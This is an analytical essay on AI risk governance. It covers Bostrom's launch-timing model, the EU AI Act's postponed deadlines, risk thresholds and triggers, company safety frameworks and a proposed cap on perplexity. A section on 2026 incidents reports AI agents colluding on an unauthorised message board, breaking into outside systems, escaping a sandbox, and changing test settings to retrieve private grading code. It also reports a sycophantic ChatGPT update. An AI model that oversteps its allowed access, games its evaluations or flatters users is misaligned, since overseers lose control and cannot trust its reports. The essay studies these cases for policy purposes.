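Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent AI could develop medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. They would then live about 1,400 years on average. If launching the AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on how long the medicine would let people live. If they would live only 60 more years, it falls to 33 per cent.

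A high limit on acceptable risk doesn't mean that people should launch immediately, because waiting may make the launch safer. With 40 years left on average and a constant death rate, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year. If the launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, waiting another year raises life expectancy only if safety research lowers that chance by at least about two percentage points. The best delay in Bostrom's models is usually less than ten years. Very slow safety progress can favour an early launch because waiting reduces the risk so little, and very fast progress favours one because the risk soon becomes small. Under many assumptions, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

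The constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year makes short delays look more harmful than they are. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, and most people's deaths are decades away. At the lower rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut a 20 per cent risk by roughly 0.6 percentage points.

The analogy with surgery is also weak because a heart patient consents to his own operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would decide for everyone, including young people, who have much more time to wait than the old. Hansson's question about what reason the decision-maker can give each person also applies here.

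Counting future generations could reverse the conclusion. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could then be worthwhile. In a post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other factors matter for deciding what is best overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

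Acemoglu and Lensman recommend decades of caution, while Bostrom recommends a few years at most, largely because they disagree about what people lose by waiting. People lose some economic output in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but in Bostrom's many die before the cure arrives. Readers who doubt that AI will extend life by centuries should therefore give much less weight to Bostrom's recommendation of short delays, while those who expect AI to cure most diseases should object that Acemoglu and Lensman leave out its main benefit.

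### The EU changes its dates

The EU's AI Act shows how hard it can be to keep to a date chosen in advance. The duties for listed high-risk uses, including public benefits, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products.

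One reason was that companies had no agreed technical standards to follow. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission requested standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. Governments were also behind. Forkast (2026) reports that by June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities to enforce the Act.

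The Commission originally proposed a flexible start date, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The duties for listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The final law has fixed dates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The flexible version would have protected people sooner if the standards had arrived early, but it would have given companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they don't guarantee that the standards will be ready. If most are still missing in late 2027, lawmakers will face the same decision again.

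The waiting example gives only limited support for this delay. Waiting made sense in that example because the danger might never arrive, whereas automated systems already refuse valid claims. An agency in the EU that wrongly refused 6,000 claims a year would wrongly refuse about 8,000 during the 16-month delay. If the duties would have prevented a quarter of those errors, the delay would leave 2,000 more people without money they were owed.

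The best defence of the delay is that the duties might not have prevented many errors in 2026, since most countries weren't ready to enforce them and companies would have had to guess what compliance required. That is a reason to delay some duties, but not all of them. Even without a European standard, an agency can log its decisions and have a caseworker review refusals, and the records would help standards bodies see which errors matter most.

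The EU postponed some duties but left in force those that already applied, including those on general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026). It therefore kept its rules for the models that may pose some of the most uncertain dangers, while delaying protection against errors that auditors can already count.

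## Setting limits and triggers, and recognising when the process fails

An organisation can tie its response to evidence rather than to a fixed date, as London's flood planners do with their adaptive pathways. A date such as 2 December 2027 will arrive whether or not anyone is ready. A threshold is a level of risk or capability above which an organisation requires further safeguards before it accepts an activity. A trigger is an observable event that starts a planned response or review.

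### Setting a limit at the benefits agency

To limit forged payslips, the agency needs an accepted level of risk, an indicator it can measure, a margin for error, a planned response, and someone with the power to enforce it. Suppose the director accepts up to 50 successful forgeries a year and her staff expect 500 attempts. The acceptable share of forgeries getting past the checks is then at most 10 per cent. Staff can measure this share by forging payslips with each new AI model and running them through the checks.

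The margin between the trigger and the limit has to allow for delay and chance. Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent pass rate for forgeries. If hiring more caseworkers takes ten weeks and better models could double the pass rate in that time, the agency has to act when the rate reaches 5 per cent. If staff test 100 forgeries when the true rate is 5 per cent, one or none will pass about 4 per cent of the time, so they should act as soon as two pass.

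This trigger will cause false alarms. If the true rate is only 1 per cent, two or more forgeries will pass in about a quarter of tests. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. A larger test can reduce false alarms without increasing missed ones. With 500 forgeries and a trigger at 17, the agency would miss a true rate of 5 per cent about as rarely as with the smaller test, and would almost never get a false alarm if the true rate were 1 per cent.

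A named person should be responsible for enforcing the response to a trigger. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends that stricter controls, independent review or suspension start automatically when a trigger is met, and that senior officials approve the triggers beforehand. When nobody clearly holds this responsibility, the paper argues, organisations swing between using AI too little and experimenting without control. At the agency, if the director's superiors judge her on how fast she pays claims, an internal auditor who can suspend automated payments would probably be a better enforcer than she would.

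### Limits on risk and limits on capability

The director's 50 forgeries are a limit on risk, and the pass rate is a limit on capability. Regulators of older industries often set limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of death as about the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. A limit like this applies directly to what people care about, but an inspector needs a credible estimate of the risk to enforce it. Experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ too much to provide one.

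A capability limit is easier to check, but it can miss changes in the risk. If forgers made 5,000 attempts instead of 500, a pass rate of only 2 per cent would let through 100 forgeries, twice what the director accepts. Conversely, if caseworkers phoned employers to confirm payslips, a model could produce excellent forgeries that did little damage.

AI companies mostly use capability limits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would need stronger safeguards. One way to test for these capabilities is to have novices attempt a simulated dangerous task, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success rates. This measures how much the model helps people, which is closer to risk than the model's own score on an exam.

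People with very different timelines can accept such a limit, because nothing happens until a model reaches it. Open Philanthropy made this point in 2025 about "if-then" commitments, but judged that the tests these commitments depend on were not on track to support them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes one reason. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some upper bound, which requires tests that a dangerous model would pass and a safe one would fail. Once models pass nearly every test, a high score no longer shows how dangerous a model is, and the company loses this evidence of safety.

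Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act on incomplete evidence, such as the interim results of a red-teaming exercise, when a harm could spread quickly. In such cases, the harm from waiting can grow much faster than the burden of acting early. Suppose a new forgery method gets 10 false claims a week past the agency, and the number doubles weekly. If staff wait five weeks for a full report, they will face 320 a week, while the burden of extra checks would have stayed about the same each week. The argument is much weaker for harms that don't spread, such as a steady rate of wrong refusals.

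### The EU code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns these ideas into commitments for the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it meets the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. These duties are separate from the Act's risk tiers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

For the most capable models, the safety chapter covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these, a company must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must add a safety margin, and it may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, and it must report serious incidents, within five days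 for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Each company decides where its own tiers begin, so two companies could both follow the code and accept quite different risks. The code does have an enforcer, the European Commission. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The underlying law defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects. Kolt and colleagues see a gap in this definition, because failures that spread between connected systems are often hard to foresee.

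### How the companies' own limits have changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* matches stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to more dangerous capabilities. The policy's margin for error worked as intended in May 2025, when the company applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed it, because it could no longer rule this out. But version 3, from February 2026, dropped the promise to stop training, regardless of what other companies did, if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would determine the pace of development. It promised regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals.

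OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development too. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would address the problem through other policies. By contrast, in September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the Critical Capability Levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and extended some safety reviews to large-scale use of models inside the company. The EU code still requires OpenAI to assess manipulation, so it keeps in place a limit that OpenAI dropped from its own framework.

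OpenAI's 2025 revision also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Mengesha finds a similar provision at Anthropic and points out that it relaxes commitments without improving anyone's ability to deal with the harm. Such provisions are understandable, because a company gains little by holding back a capability that is available elsewhere. But if every company has one, a single company's mistake could lower the safeguards at all of them.

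Outside enforcement of these frameworks is limited. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

### Milestones that passed, and plans that don't meet

Writing down a trigger doesn't ensure that anyone will respond. Sarma and colleagues at RAND caution against treating indicators of AI progress as "trip wires". AI systems have already passed professional exams, solved tests that their designers expected to last for years, and reached huge numbers of users, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances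 nobody foresaw. They would use indicators to structure regular assessments, without committing governments to a particular response.

This conflicts with the advice to make controls start automatically, but an organisation can safely follow that advice for small, reversible steps and leave larger decisions to people. For example, the agency can automatically start a week of manual checks on every new claim from one employer, but people who can look at the circumstances should decide whether to abandon its software. Sarma and colleagues also propose triggers for changing one's mind. For instance, if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, planners who had assumed a long timeline should revise it. Such a trigger is useful even if it leads only to a meeting, as long as the people there can change the plan.

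Mengesha looks at what would happen after a trigger. The companies have clear internal thresholds and named decision-makers, but each company's plan covers only that company and handles one type of hazard at a time. No framework clearly sets out what would happen if a model copied itself out of a company's computers but couldn't improve itself any further. Companies, infrastructure operators and regulators also have no agreed procedure for escalating the problem. Public health has such a procedure in the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time.

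Mengesha's remedy is a registry run by a public authority. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans setting out what they would do in a range of scenarios, and the authority would look for gaps and conflicts. Participants might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha admits that organisations could file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. Regular drills would expose some of these plans. A company that discovered an intruder could use even a modest registry to find out whom to call.

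### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, adds that on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code.

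Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests, so carelessness at one laboratory can't explain the pattern.

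People had foreseen much of this. The companies already listed cyberattacks among the dangers, and the Institute for Security and Technology's exercises in 2025 had shown that monitoring and response were not keeping up with the models. The safeguards that failed were fairly ordinary barriers between agents and between tests and the internet. The companies had apparently prepared better for what a model might do after release than for what it might do during safety tests before release.

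This is a problem for capability limits in general, because a company has to test a model to find out whether it has a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI treats this as separate from the break-in. A rule that requires the strictest safeguards only for Critical models works only if the company can identify such a model before the tests cause any harm. A safer rule would require the company to contain every new model as if it were Critical until tests show otherwise.

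OpenAI said it was securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning, and working more on alignment. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the same day that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a pause in September that also followed an escape and that OpenAI said came "at a real competitive cost". These pauses are good evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop without a government order. They are weaker evidence that companies can be left to enforce their own limits, because OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what would justify starting again.

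California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such suits give companies a strong reason to contain their tests. They could also discourage companies from writing down dangers, since a framework that lists cyberattacks helps to show that the company foresaw them. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by requiring companies to list the dangers.

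By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts such tests as research. If they are right, the EU's main enforcer has little power over a model until it reaches the market, although these models did their damage during testing.

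### The proposal for limits on capability

The incidents also led to proposals for shared limits for companies. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), recommended perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, which they call pretraining loss because it measures a model after the first stage of training, when it learns from large amounts of text.

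Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. The table compares their proposal with the existing limits.

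| | EU code | Companies' frameworks | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the limit lies | Each company decides | Each company decides | Not stated; should depend on whether people can still monitor models |
| Indicator | Measurable tiers, mainly of capability | Tests for listed capabilities | Perplexity |
| Response | Further safeguards, or no release | Further safeguards, with exceptions | No further step until safeguards are adequate |
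| Enforcer | European Commission | Mostly the company | Not stated |

A shared limit on perplexity might be crude, but every company would know where it was. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to pay jointly to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know where the threshold lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that a limit on perplexity would give companies time to find better ways to train models and a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. Perplexity doesn't capture this second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica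 (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss alone would have treated the models as equals because their pretraining loss was roughly the same.

Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing companies' figures. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could stay within the limit by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, since such a model would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good and is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe. Their conclusion that it could be one part of a larger set of limits seems right, because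 a second limit on test results after all training would have caught o3.

The limit needs a larger margin when progress is faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the companies had set a limit 0.1 below the best current model's loss, they would reach it in about four and a half years at the old rate, but in under eight months at the new one. A committee that met once a year might not meet until after the limit had been passed.

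The lack of an enforcer is a more serious gap than the choice of measure. OpenAI has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the capabilities of today's best models. An agreement among a few American companies would not bind the developers of those other models. It could still help by gaining time, as long as governments used that time to decide who would check the figures and what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

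### Signs that the process is failing

The process fails when decision-makers count only the harms they can measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days. An assessor should look for warnings that staff wrote down but left out of the decision because they had no numbers to support them.

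**Organisations can loosen limits when they are about to reach them.** About a week before Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model. The old standard may have been unrealistic, and organisations should correct bad limits. But a correction is more convincing if it comes well before anyone has to meet the limit, and if someone with nothing to gain from a release approves it. If the agency raised its accepted number of forgeries from 50 to 80 in the month it counted 60, an auditor should ask whether it had any reason for the change other than the count.

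**Assessors depend on the people they assess.** OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. They also describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking but released a substantially different version. Both cases gave outsiders less reason to trust the scores, though neither proves that a score was false. The agency would have the same problem if its software vendor chose which claims the auditors could see.

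**No one is responsible for slow harms.** Mengesha says the companies' frameworks have no explicit trigger for psychological harm that develops in vulnerable people over long use of a chatbot. Unlike a break-in, which has a date, a victim and a security team, this harm may never produce a single event that obliges anyone to act. The agency's yearly staff cuts were similar. One person should be responsible for the total and be required to object when it reaches a set figure, such as 60 caseworkers.

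**Reviews change nothing.** From 2015 Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over every fortnight, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reviewed the scheme in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients. The scheme's explanations of debts improved, but the government kept relying on averaged income until November 2019. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the method needed new legislation, and that departments had misled the Ombudsman. An assessor can list an agency's last ten reviews and note what each one changed. If audits kept finding too many wrong refusals and nobody altered the software, the staffing or the limit, she should find out who had the power to do so.
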